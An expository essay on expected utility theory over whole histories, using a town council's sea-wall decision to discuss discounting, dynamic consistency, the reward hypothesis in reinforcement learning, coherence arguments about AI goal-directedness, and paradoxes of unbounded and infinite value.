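Suppose the council divides its two centuries into three equal spans and scores the town's condition in each, from 1 for poor to 3 for good. In the history (1, 2, 3) the town improves, and in (3, 2, 1) it declines. Both histories' scores add up to 6. If (3, 3, 3) has a utility of 100 and (1, 1, 1) a utility of 0, the council's judgments about which lotteries are equally good might give the improvement a utility of 60 and the decline 45. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow this because they apply to lotteries over whole histories and place no conditions on how a history's utility depends on its parts.

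Promises can matter in the same way. Suppose the council can build either a slipway or a library in 2040, and in 2030 it may or may not have promised the fishermen a slipway.

| | Slipway in 2040 | Library in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| No promise in 2030 | 40 | 50 |
| Slipway promised in 2030 | 60 | 30 |

The town would look the same in 2040 whether or not the council had promised anyone a slipway. The two cases can still have different utilities, because utilities belong to whole histories, and a history includes the promise.

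*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that we can still write such a utility as a sum over time if we give unfinished histories a utility too and credit each step with the change it makes. Suppose the improving history has a utility of 10 after its first span, 30 after its second and 60 at the end. Its spans then contribute 10, 20 and 30. If the declining history has a utility of 35, then 50, then 45, its spans contribute 35, 15 and −5. The middle span has a score of 2 in both histories but contributes 20 in one and 15 in the other, because its contribution depends on everything before it. The claim that value adds up over time is therefore empty unless we add that a span's contribution depends on that span alone.

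### Discounting is an extra assumption

Economists usually do say that, and they also make later spans count for less. According to *Choquet expected utility across time* (2019), the standard formula comes from the economist Paul Samuelson and is older than any set of axioms for it. It gives a stream of conditions x₁, x₂, x₃, … the value

u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …,

where the discount factor ρ lies between 0 and 1. Small differences in a yearly factor become large over two centuries. The table shows what remains of a benefit worth 1.

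| Yearly factor | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 0.366 | 0.134 |
| 0.97 | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.0023 |

Suppose building the wall takes 5 units of value from today's residents and brings the residents of year 200 a certain benefit of 100. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, that benefit counts as 13.4, so the wall is worth building. With a factor of 0.97, it counts as 0.23, so the wall is not worth building. Councils with either factor satisfy all four axioms, and so does a council that counts every year equally. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that increasing the factor from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant, endless benefit by over 10%. The same change raises the value of a benefit in year 200 by about 22%.

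Expected utility theory gives less weight to a future benefit that might not arrive. If the town had a 1% chance each year of being abandoned for good, a benefit in year 200 would have only a 13.4% chance of reaching anyone, and the theory would weight it by that probability. A discount factor in Samuelson's formula reduces the benefit's weight even when it is certain to arrive.

The formula also forbids preferences that the four axioms allow. Take the value of (1, 2, 3) and subtract the value of (3, 2, 1). The middle terms cancel, which leaves

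−(1 − ρ²)(u(3) − u(1)).

This is negative whenever ρ is below 1 and a good span is better than a poor one. A discounter must therefore prefer the decline, which puts the good span first. The council assigned 60 to the improvement and 45 to the decline, so it cannot be a discounter, whatever its discount factor, though it satisfies every axiom of expected utility.

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans ranked endless streams of consumption without uncertainty and looked for conditions on preferences that would lead to impatience. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) restates his two main conditions and repairs his proof.

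*Separability* means that when two streams are the same in some periods, the preference between them does not depend on what happens in those periods. The HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* calls a condition of this kind non-complementarity. It rules out preferences that a council may have because it dislikes relapses. If the town will do well from the third decade onwards, the council may prefer (1, 3, 3, 3, …), a lasting recovery, to (3, 1, 3, 3, …), which includes a relapse. If the town will do badly from then on, the council may prefer (3, 1, 1, 1, …), a single decline, to (1, 3, 1, 1, …), a recovery that fails. Both comparisons are between 1 then 3 and 3 then 1, but the preference reverses when the shared continuation changes.

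*Stationarity* means that if two streams begin with the same period, dropping that period and moving the rest one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a councillor would rather have a slightly better marsh in 101 years than a slightly worse one in 100 years. By stationarity, she should also prefer the better marsh in one year to the worse one now, but many people would not wait. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model. Observed violations led economists to hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount per year is steep at first and then flattens out.

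These conditions lead to Samuelson's formula. Separability, with some continuity assumptions, makes the value of a stream a sum, v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …, in which each period has its own function. By stationarity, if the first period is held fixed, v₂, v₃, … must rank the remaining outcomes the same way v₁, v₂, … rank them when they all occur one period earlier. Two such sums give the same ranking only if one is a multiple of the other, apart from added constants. So, up to those constants, v₂ is ρ times v₁, v₃ is ρ times v₂, and so on.

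These steps do not determine the value of ρ. It has to be below 1 because the streams never end, and an endless sum of equal benefits has no finite value. If the streams ended after two centuries, ρ could equal 1.

Bleichrodt and colleagues found two gaps in the original argument. Koopmans never said which streams a person has to rank, and if she has to rank all of them, his axioms imply that utility is bounded, which he had not foreseen. Their own version of the argument applies only to streams that meet further conditions. One of these, tail robustness, means roughly that events far enough in the future have little effect on the ranking. Someone who cares about the very distant future might well reject this assumption, though it is convenient for a proof.

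Even under Koopmans's conditions, the discounted sum need not be the utility that expected utility theory averages. Two councils could rank all certain streams by the same sum and still disagree about gambles. Suppose the first uses the sum as its utility and the second uses the sum's square root. The second, more cautious council is indifferent between a certain sum of 9 and an even chance of 16 or 4, since √9 = 3 and the average of √16 and √4 is also 3. The first prefers the gamble, because the average of 16 and 4 is 10, more than 9. Settling the disagreement requires conditions on lotteries over streams, and Epstein (1983) supplied some by adding a stationarity postulate to von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework.

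### Keeping to a plan

A preference over histories can satisfy the four axioms and still lead someone to make poor choices over time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes a person who chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth of its value with each day of delay. The person adds up the two kinds of value.

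| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the table will be the same every day, so the person will keep playing. The result is a life of play, the worst of the four histories. Each day the person ranks histories by a utility function, so they break none of the four axioms.

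What the procrastinator lacks is dynamic consistency. This is the requirement that someone's ranking today of plans for what to do after an action match their ranking once they have taken it. (Pitis goes on to prove that it is generally impossible to combine people with different discount factors while keeping this property.)

Dynamic consistency gives value a recursive form, in which the value of a course of action is an amount for the present step plus a multiple of the value of what follows. Pitis's 2019 paper derives this for prospects. A prospect is a starting state and a plan for acting from then on, considered before any uncertainty is resolved. The state must include anything in the past that still matters, such as an outstanding promise.

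The proof relies on the uniqueness of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities apart from their zero and unit. Suppose the council is about to build the wall and is comparing plans for looking after it. Its utilities for the plans after building must give the same order as its utilities now for building and then following each plan. So one set must be a rescaling of the other:

utility now = R + Γ × expected utility after the step,

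where Γ is positive, and both R and Γ may depend on the current state and on the action.

If the council would value regular maintenance at 80 after building and neglect at 20, and now values the two complete plans at 60 and 30, then Γ = (60 − 30)/(80 − 20) = 0.5 and R = 60 − 0.5 × 80 = 20. If a third plan, to maintain the wall for only fifty years, would be worth 50 after building, it must be worth 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 45 now.

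Γ works like a discount factor, except that it can vary from step to step. In Pitis's example, a walker follows a cliff forever along one of three parallel paths. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down a level but cannot climb back, and Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. No fixed factor below 1 fits all these numbers. With a factor of 0.9, calculating from the utilities of the other routes gives −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle path, which reverses their order. Yet the original utilities satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms, which are the usual four, dynamic consistency and two technical ones.

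Γ can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the weight on the distant future eventually fades. Epstein had reached a similar recursion in which the factor never exceeds 1, because he assumes that every sequence of steps has a utility within fixed limits. If some step had a factor above 1, repeatedly adding it to the front of a history would make the utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that many such sequences cannot happen, and that a chess player does not need a view about a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. This reply is much like the objection to Savage's constant acts, and it seems right here too, since the council need not say how good it would be to build the same wall every year for eternity.

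### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions preferences must meet for this to be true.

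They begin with preferences over lotteries on finite histories. The four axioms already make a weak version of the hypothesis true, since each step can receive the change it makes in the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the complete past, and a program with limited memory may be unable to compute it. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any step t and any histories A and B,

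u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues can state this without utilities. When γ is 1, it means that an even chance of "t, then A" or B is exactly as good as an even chance of "t, then B" or A. The person doesn't mind which of the two histories t delays.

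They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a history has the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r is the reward. This is again the recursive form, with a factor that never exceeds 1.

The council that keeps its promises fails the fifth axiom. The slipway is 10 worse than the library without the promise but 30 better when the promise comes first, so γ would have to be −3. Taking turns also fails the axiom. Suppose the council repairs one end of the wall each decade and thinks the two ends should alternate. Whichever end it repaired last, repairing the other is now better. Bowling and colleagues analyse a case with this structure, in which the only acceptable policies take different actions in two different states, and they attribute the problem to the fifth axiom.

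One can keep the reward by including more in the description of each step. "The council builds the slipway it promised" would then be a different step from "the council builds a slipway". But the axioms require the council to rank every sequence of steps, including one in which it builds the slipway it promised without having promised anything.

Later work treats the hypothesis as an assumption about goals rather than a fact. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, says that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it as one of the three dogmas because a reward function cannot express goals that someone is unable to compare or unwilling to trade off. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) want agents to work out how much weight to give delays,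 risks and competing objectives, and to revise those weights as priorities change. Agents would have no need to work out the weight of delays if the axioms of expected utility already fixed the discount factor.

### The parent who tosses a coin

Treating whole histories as outcomes makes the theory more flexible, but some critics think it also makes the theory empty, because redescribing the outcomes can remove any apparent violation of an axiom.

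A parent has one treat and two children, Ann and Ben. The parent is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but would rather toss a fair coin than do either. This violates independence. Mixing "Ann gets it" half and half with "Ben gets it" produces the coin toss, and mixing "Ben gets it" with itself still gives Ben the treat. Since the parent is indifferent between the original options, independence requires indifference between the mixtures too. If each child getting the treat has a utility of 50, the toss has a utility of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, and no other choice of utilities makes the toss better than giving the treat to either child for certain.

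Most people would agree with the parent that a toss is fairer. The usual solution is to count fairness as part of the outcome, so that "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the treat because her parent picked her". If the outcomes with a toss are worth 55 and those without are worth 50, the toss is worth 55 and independence holds.

Treating histories as outcomes also explains what the parent should do next, so it does more than save the axiom. Suppose the coin lands in Ann's favour, and Ben says, "You preferred a toss to giving Ann the treat, so toss again." If the only outcomes were "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it", his argument would hold, and he could repeat it after every toss Ann won, leaving the parent in the same position as the procrastinator. With histories as outcomes, giving Ann the treat now is worth 55, because there has already been a fair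 toss, and another would add nothing.

Redescribing the outcomes creates a problem, though, because the parent must still rank every mixture of them. One mixture gives a 90% chance of "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" and a 10% chance of "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss", but a toss with those chances would not be fair. Another gives "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" for certain, which means a fair toss that Ben could not have won. These lotteries are contradictory, much like Savage's thriving town under the sea, and Jeffrey's theory again avoids the problem.

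Redescribing outcomes can make much stranger preferences fit the theory. In Allais's gamble, winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may feel worse than winning nothing when there was no certain prize. If these are different outcomes, the pair of choices people usually make breaks no axiom. Redescription can even remove a cycle. Suppose the council would choose the wall over raised dunes, the dunes over doing nothing, and doing nothing over the wall. This breaks transitivity unless "the wall, when the alternative was dunes" is a different outcome from "the wall, when the alternative was nothing". If every option is redescribed this way, the three choices involve six different outcomes, so no cycle is left.

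### Shah's argument that anything maximises some utility

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied this thought to whole patterns of behaviour in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Coherence arguments, he explains, are arguments that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does strictly better in at least one situation. Shah was disputing an inference people had drawn from these arguments, that a highly capable AI would maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue goals single-mindedly.

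Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always does what it would actually do in each situation, and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, which maximises a function that equals 1 as long as it twitches in just the way it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a simpler version, in which the agent's actual history has a higher utility than any other.

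The construction also covers people who seem to be losing out, such as the woman who trades in a circle and pays to get A back. A tourist who pays for a round trip also ends up where she started with less money, but nobody thinks she is irrational, because she wanted the trip. If the woman's utilities attach to histories, she may have wanted the swaps. Likewise, a council that built the sea wall every spring and demolished it every autumn would be maximising a utility function that ranks that history highest.

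*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the reasoning in two premises: every behaviour maximises some utility function, and not every behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. According to the comment, this reasoning is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Shah's argument is correct about what the axioms exclude, but the utility function it produces is a very poor description of anyone. It gives 0 to every history that departs from the agent's behaviour, so the council with the seasonal wall would have to be indifferent between two such histories even if the town thrived in one and drowned in the other. If the councillors say they would prefer the thriving town, they do not have that utility function. The function is also useless for making decisions,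 because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the council will do. It fits the council's actions in the same sense that a function could fit those of the town council that always backed its largest building contractor.

### Limits on redescription

Broome answers the emptiness objection with a rule that two outcomes may count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The parent passes this test, since fairness is a good reason to prefer one way of handing out a treat to another. The council with the cycle probably fails it, unless it can explain why a wall becomes better or worse because dunes were the alternative. For example, if a local charity had offered to pay for the dunes, choosing the wall might insult the charity.

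The rule restores much of the theory's force but makes it somewhat less neutral. Before applying independence or transitivity, we must decide which differences a rational person could care about, and the axioms don't settle that. The first premise of the argument about long-term value was that the axioms constrain the pattern of preferences and not their content. Under Broome's rule, they constrain the pattern only once someone has judged the content. This is easy for money and umbrellas, but harder for two futures that differ only in whether the town kept a promise to people who died a century ago, because reasonable people disagree about whether that matters.

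Another answer lets the person who has the preferences judge which differences matter. She may care about anything, but there will be many things she doesn't care about, and she can say so. Two histories that differ only in those things are then the same outcome for her, and two plans must be equally good if each outcome is as likely under one as under the other. Suppose the council says it cares only about how many people are flooded and how much marsh survives. It can no longer excuse a cycle in its preferences by distinguishing a wall chosen over dunes from a wall chosen over nothing, because it has said it doesn't care which alternatives it turned down. To keep the cycle, it has to withdraw that statement.

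How much this constrains the council depends on how much the council leaves out. If it scores each of the twenty decades as good or bad, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories.

| What the council accepts | Numbers it can still choose |
|---|---|
| A utility for each history | 1,048,574 |
| A sum in which each decade has its own weight | 19 |
| A sum with a constant discount factor | 1 |

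Choosing a zero and a unit fixes two of the numbers in the first row. In the sums, a bad decade counts as 0 and a good first decade as 1, which leaves nineteen weights, and a constant discount factor determines all of them. A few questions could show that a council does not discount at a constant rate as it claims, but a council that claimed only to have a utility for each history could answer more than a million questions about single histories without contradicting itself.

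The council could still contradict itself about gambles. If it judges one history exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best history and otherwise the worst, and another exactly as good as a 40% chance, then it must judge a coin toss between the two exactly as good as a 50% chance. The theory therefore constrains the council's judgments even when outcomes are whole histories, as long as the histories do not record which gamble produced them. If they do, the council can avoid the contradiction by treating each result of the coin toss as a new outcome with its own utility.

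I would expect a sensible council to stop somewhere between the extremes.

If a council counts every detail of a history as part of the outcome, no two of its decisions involve the same outcome, so it cannot learn much from its past choices. Pitis makes the related point that when we infer someone's preferences from their past behaviour, we can predict little about their future behaviour without strong assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

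### Whether histories should obey independence

Pitis also doubts that histories are the right things to rank. In the 2023 paper, Pitis finds it unclear why rankings of trajectories (histories of states and actions) should satisfy independence without further assumptions. People often judge a history partly by what could have happened instead.

For example, the best outcome in the sea-wall table, with a utility of 100, is that the council builds nothing and the sea rises only a little. Some residents would call that history lucky rather than good, because the council ran a 40% risk of losing the town. They might think much better of the same two centuries if the risk had been one in a million. For them, the value of the history depends on the lottery it came from, but independence requires an outcome to contribute the same value to every lottery it appears in.

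The council could include the risk in the history, as the parent did with the toss. It would then have to rank lotteries such as one that is certain to result in "the town ran a 40% risk of ruin and escaped". That lottery contradicts itself, because a town that is certain to escape runs no risk of ruin, just as a toss that Ben could not have won is not fair.

Pitis prefers to rank prospects, whose risk is not yet resolved, and then derive the value of each history from the recursive form. This suits the council fairly well, since it can choose a policy but not a history. But the council only chooses between policies that start from the town as it is now, while Pitis's theorem also needs a ranking of policies that start from different states. Pitis admits that such preferences are difficult to observe, and in the 2019 paper makes sense of them by imagining someone who chooses from behind a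 "veil of ignorance", before knowing which state they will start from. The council would have to compare maintaining a wall in a town that has one with restoring a marsh in a town that never built one, although it will never face that choice.

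## Endless futures and unlimited stakes

The sea wall's effects stop after two centuries, but someone who cares about long-term value may want to look much further ahead. Expected utility theory can in principle handle a very long future with a fixed limit. It faces difficulties in principle if the future is certain to end but has no limit on how long it might last or how good it might be, or if the future never ends.

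### Long, unlimited and endless

Suppose the council looks a million years ahead and still scores each decade as good or bad. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, a number with 30,103 digits. Nobody could list them all, but that is only a practical obstacle. Because the number is finite, there is a best history and a worst one, and the council can measure all the others against lotteries between those two, as it did for the sea wall. If each good decade adds 1 to a history's utility, the best history has a utility of 100,000, and no discounting is needed.

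A future can be certain to end and still have an infinite expected length. Suppose the town has a 1/2 chance of dying out in its first century, a 1/3 chance in its second if it survives the first, a 1/4 chance in its third if it survives the second, and so on. Its chance of completing n centuries is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero, so the town is certain to end. Yet the expected number of centuries it completes is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

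Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, notes that a falling risk can make expected lifetime infinite, and so can uncertainty about a constant risk. If the council knows that the yearly risk never changes but thinks every value between 0 and 1% is equally likely, the town's expected lifetime is infinite, because very small risks contribute so much to the average.

If the town never ends and every century is worth 1, the total value of that single history is infinite, so the difficulty arises even before we consider probabilities.

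### The St Petersburg gamble

The standard example of unlimited stakes is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the result is an outcome with a utility of 2ⁿ. The expected utility is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although every possible result is finite.

Bernoulli proposed his 1738 rule to deal with a version of this gamble that paid in money. He let utility rise more slowly than wealth, which made the expected utility finite. This doesn't help if the payoffs are already measured in utility. As long as utility has no upper limit, there is always an outcome good enough for the next toss.

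Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows unbounded utility because it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and such lotteries always have finite expected utility. Their continuity axiom also allows it, since even an outcome with a utility of a trillion can be outweighed if its probability is small enough.

The St Petersburg gamble has infinitely many outcomes, so the theorem does not determine its value. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains that this remains true even if the council also ranks infinite lotteries and its rankings obey all four axioms. The axioms only govern mixtures of finitely many lotteries at a time, so an infinite lottery's utility can be unrelated to the utilities of its outcomes.

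Suppose the council gives the St Petersburg gamble a utility of 10. The first eleven tosses contribute 1 each, or 11 in total. There is a 1 in 2,048 chance that all eleven land tails, after which the council holds the rest of the gamble. For the whole to be worth 10, the rest must have a utility of −2,048, even though its smallest payoff is 4,096. The council would therefore prefer an outcome worth 0 to a gamble that is certain to deliver at least 4,096. This violates none of the four axioms. Any other finite utility for the gamble leads to the same absurdity after enough tosses.

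### Why Savage's axioms require a limit

Savage's seventh postulate does forbid it. The postulate has two halves, and both also apply when we consider only what happens given some event:

- if every consequence of an act is at least as good as some other act, then so is the act itself;
- if no consequence of an act is better than some other act, then neither is the act itself.

Because of these conditions, utility must be bounded in Savage's full theory, as the decision theorist Peter Fishburn reported in 1970. If utility had no upper limit, the St Petersburg gamble would be one of the acts the council has to rank.

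A shortened version of the gamble stops after n tosses and pays 0 if they all land tails. It has finitely many consequences, and its expected utility is n. The two gambles differ only if the first n tosses all land tails, and then the full gamble always pays more than 0. By the first half of the postulate, the full gamble is therefore at least as good as the shortened one for every n. Since n can exceed the utility of any single consequence, the full gamble must be better than all of them.

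A second gamble pays 4 instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads and is otherwise identical to the original. It is therefore better than the original. But each of its possible consequences is worse than the original gamble, so by the second half of the postulate it cannot be better. The contradiction disappears only if the payoffs cannot keep doubling.

The council could drop the seventh postulate and rank only acts with finitely many consequences, as Gaifman and Liu do. Utility can then be unlimited. This is enough for decisions when the longest possible future is known. It does not cover a town that is certain to end but has no latest possible end date.

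### Tiny chances of enormous value

Limited and unlimited utility both have consequences that are hard to accept, even when every lottery has finitely many outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

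Every swap looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how good gambles are must have one of three features:

- *Timidity*: for some payoff, even a slight drop in its probability is too much for any larger payoff to make up for.
- *Recklessness*: however good a certain payoff is, and however tiny a probability, some larger payoff with that probability is better.
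- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, the devil can always offer a payoff big enough to make up for the next small drop in probability, and he can reach any probability above zero in finitely many steps. By transitivity, the final gamble is better than the original certainty under the theory, so the theory is reckless.

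Expected utility theory includes transitivity, so its followers must be either timid, if their utility has an upper limit, or reckless, if it doesn't. For example, if the council values n thousand years of thriving at 100 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), its utility has an upper limit of 100, so it will be timid.

| Years of thriving | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 75 |
| 5,000 | 96.88 |
| 10,000 | 99.902 |
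| 20,000 | 99.9999 |

A longer future is always worth more, but its value never reaches 100. A 99.9% chance of any longer future is therefore worth less than 99.9, so the council would choose a certain 10,000 years over a 99.9% chance of a billion years.

Beckstead and Thomas object that a limit makes the value of our actions depend on places and times we cannot affect. If the table applies to all the thriving there has ever been, another thousand years adds 12.5 if the world has already had 2,000, but only 0.05 if it has already had 10,000. The council would therefore have to find out how well the Bronze Age went before it could decide what the town's future is worth.

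They also describe a utopia whose records show an equally happy past, though there is a far-fetched theory that somebody forged them. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the records are false and there were no good years before now, and a 99.9% chance that there have been 20,000. With the table's utilities, a policy that adds ten good years if the records are false has about fourteen times the expected utility of one that adds a thousand if they are true. So a limit on utility can make the council chase a remote possibility, which the limit had seemed to prevent.

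Another argument against timidity starts with a raffle ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. The ticket could instead be linked to a mechanism that, if the ticket wins, saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and fails 1% of the time, saving only 999. This seems clearly better. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and later changes continue the pattern. After a thousand changes, the mechanism has a 0.099 probability of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves none if it fails. If each change was an improvement, the final mechanism is better than the original raffle, but a timid theory implies that in some case of this kind it is not.

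Setting the limit very high does not avoid the problem. The theory is still timid by definition, but it ranks real long shots much as a reckless theory would. Suppose a history's utility reaches half its limit only after a billion years. Over two centuries, utility then rises almost exactly in proportion to time, so the limit makes no practical difference to the sea wall. But a one-in-a-million chance of a billion years is worth more than three times as much as two centuries for certain.

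Recklessness has problems of its own. A person whose utility has no upper limit would swap any result of the St Petersburg gamble for a fresh chance to play it. With two separate St Petersburg tickets, they would trade any result of the second for a chance to play the first, even though neither ticket is better than the other. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory, including those that do not use expected utility, leads to gambles of this kind unless it denies that an option is at least as good as another when it turns out at least as well in every case. If infinite payoffs are possible, a reckless theory also ranks any chance of one, however small, above every certain finite payoff.

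Giving up expected utility theory therefore helps less than it seems to. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which gives extra weight to the worst results, still leads to reckless choices unless utility has an upper limit. Another proposal is to ignore outcomes whose probabilities fall below some threshold. But "the town thrives for ten years" covers countless slightly different outcomes, and if each is improbable enough, the council would ignore them all. Ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a gamble fixes this, but then a tiny change in probability near the threshold matters more than any change in the payoff.

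Timidity seems the lesser problem for someone who wants to rank every gamble, because at least Savage's axioms remain consistent. It is still a substantial ethical commitment, because a limit on utility rules out the view, which many people hold, that saving each additional village matters as much as saving the first, however many there are.

### Futures with no expected value

The St Petersburg gamble at least has an infinite expectation. Some gambles have none. In the Pasadena game, the value is 2 with a probability of 1/2, −2 with a probability of 1/4, 8/3 with a probability of 1/8, and so on, with the sign alternating. Multiplying each value by its probability gives

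1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ….

In this order, the sum of the terms approaches 0.69. If we take two negative terms after each positive one, the sum approaches 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Nothing in the gamble favours one order over another, so the gamble has no expected value.

Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that humanity's future has no expected value. He assumes that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, that the value of a history is the sum of the value in its lives, and that options rank by expected value. Many people who think we should give priority to the distant future rely on these same assumptions. If he is right, the assumptions cannot rank any option above another, because every option is a gamble over the whole future.

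Wilkinson's simpler argument is that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game with moral value at stake. If the probability of this is above zero, the whole future has no expected value. He is not convinced by this argument. One might know that no physical device could produce unlimited payoffs, and even someone who refuses to rule out any *outcome* need not give every possible *gamble* a probability above zero.

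Wilkinson's main argument starts from a time so distant that we have no specific evidence about what happens after it. Humanity might survive until then, and its later value might come from separate clusters of civilisation that reproduce themselves. He argues that our evidence about such a future supports a probability distribution with no expected value, even though every outcome is finite. This happens in the Agnesi game, which has a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink so slowly that the good half contributes positive infinity to the expectation and the bad half contributes negative infinity.

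The conclusion depends heavily on how the tails of the distribution behave, which is where we have the least evidence. It also depends on value being unlimited in both directions. If utility has an upper and a lower limit, every gamble has an expected utility, including the Pasadena and Agnesi games. Wilkinson recognises that suitable attitudes to risk would solve the problem similarly, and calls this a surprising argument for risk aversion. But he prefers to keep value unlimited and extends expected value theory with a new rule for comparing such gambles.

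A council facing Wilkinson's future breaks none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because their theorem doesn't cover lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. But the council can't guide its decision by adding up value over the whole future, as it had hoped.

### Counting every century equally

Endless futures are hard to rank even when no risk is involved. Two principles for ranking them seem reasonable. The first, which economists call the Pareto principle, is that one history is better overall than another if it is better in some century and at least as good in all the others. The second is that timing alone does not matter, so swapping what happens in two centuries leaves a history equally good.

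The second principle must apply only to finitely many swaps. Compare a history that is good only in centuries 1, 3, 5, 7, … with one that is good only in centuries 1, 5, 9, …, where all the other centuries are bad. Both contain infinitely many good centuries and infinitely many bad ones, so we could turn either history into the other by rearranging infinitely many centuries. But the first history is better by the Pareto principle.

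With that restriction, a ranking of endless histories can satisfy both principles, but no function that assigns a real number to each history can. In 1965, the economist Peter Diamond proved this for continuous functions, which are roughly those where a slight change in a history makes only a slight difference to its value. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved it for all functions.

The impossibility arises even if each century can only be good or bad. Suppose we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and pair the first with century 1, the second with century 2, and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let H(r) be the history in which a century is good if its fraction is below r and bad otherwise. Let H⁺(r) be the same history with one bad century made good. H⁺(r) must have a higher value than H(r), so there is a gap between their values.

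If s is a number larger than r, H(s) has all the good centuries of H(r) and infinitely many more, so after at most one swap it is better than H⁺(r). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps contain the same fraction because they do not overlap. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so there cannot be a different fraction for every r.

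This argument does not use probabilities, so the conflict would affect any theory that scores histories with real numbers, whether it averages the scores, looks only at the worst case or does something else with them. Limiting utility does not help, since the proof also applies to values between 0 and 100.

Expected utility theory has the same problem. If the council satisfied all four axioms for lotteries over every endless history, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would guarantee the existence of the function that Basu and Mitra ruled out. A council that accepts both principles must therefore break at least one axiom, even though the axioms contain no dates.

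The conflict also depends on ranking an enormous variety of futures. Suppose the council considers only histories that eventually become good forever or bad forever. It can assign a utility of 50 + 50/(k + 1) to a history with k bad centuries before lasting success, and 50 − 50/(m + 1) to a history with m good centuries before lasting decline. The timing of the exceptional centuries does not affect these utilities, and every improvement raises them. The council can take expected utilities over these endless histories and satisfy all four axioms.

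### The button that someone must press some day

The axioms also allow preferences over endless histories that nobody could evaluate by watching them unfold. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. Utility takes only two values, both finite, so the agent's ranking of lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

This utility is discontinuous in time. If the agent first presses the button on day 1,000, the first 999 days are identical to those of the history in which the button is never pressed. One history is worth 10 and the other −10, and the gap stays the same however late the first press comes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom allows this because it concerns small changes in probability, not long stretches of time. A discounted sum with a limit on each day's value rules it out, because days far enough in the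 future can make almost no difference to the total.

No computer program can calculate this utility from a day-by-day record. A program can answer 10 once it reaches a day with a press, but it can never answer −10, because after any finite number of days a press could still come.

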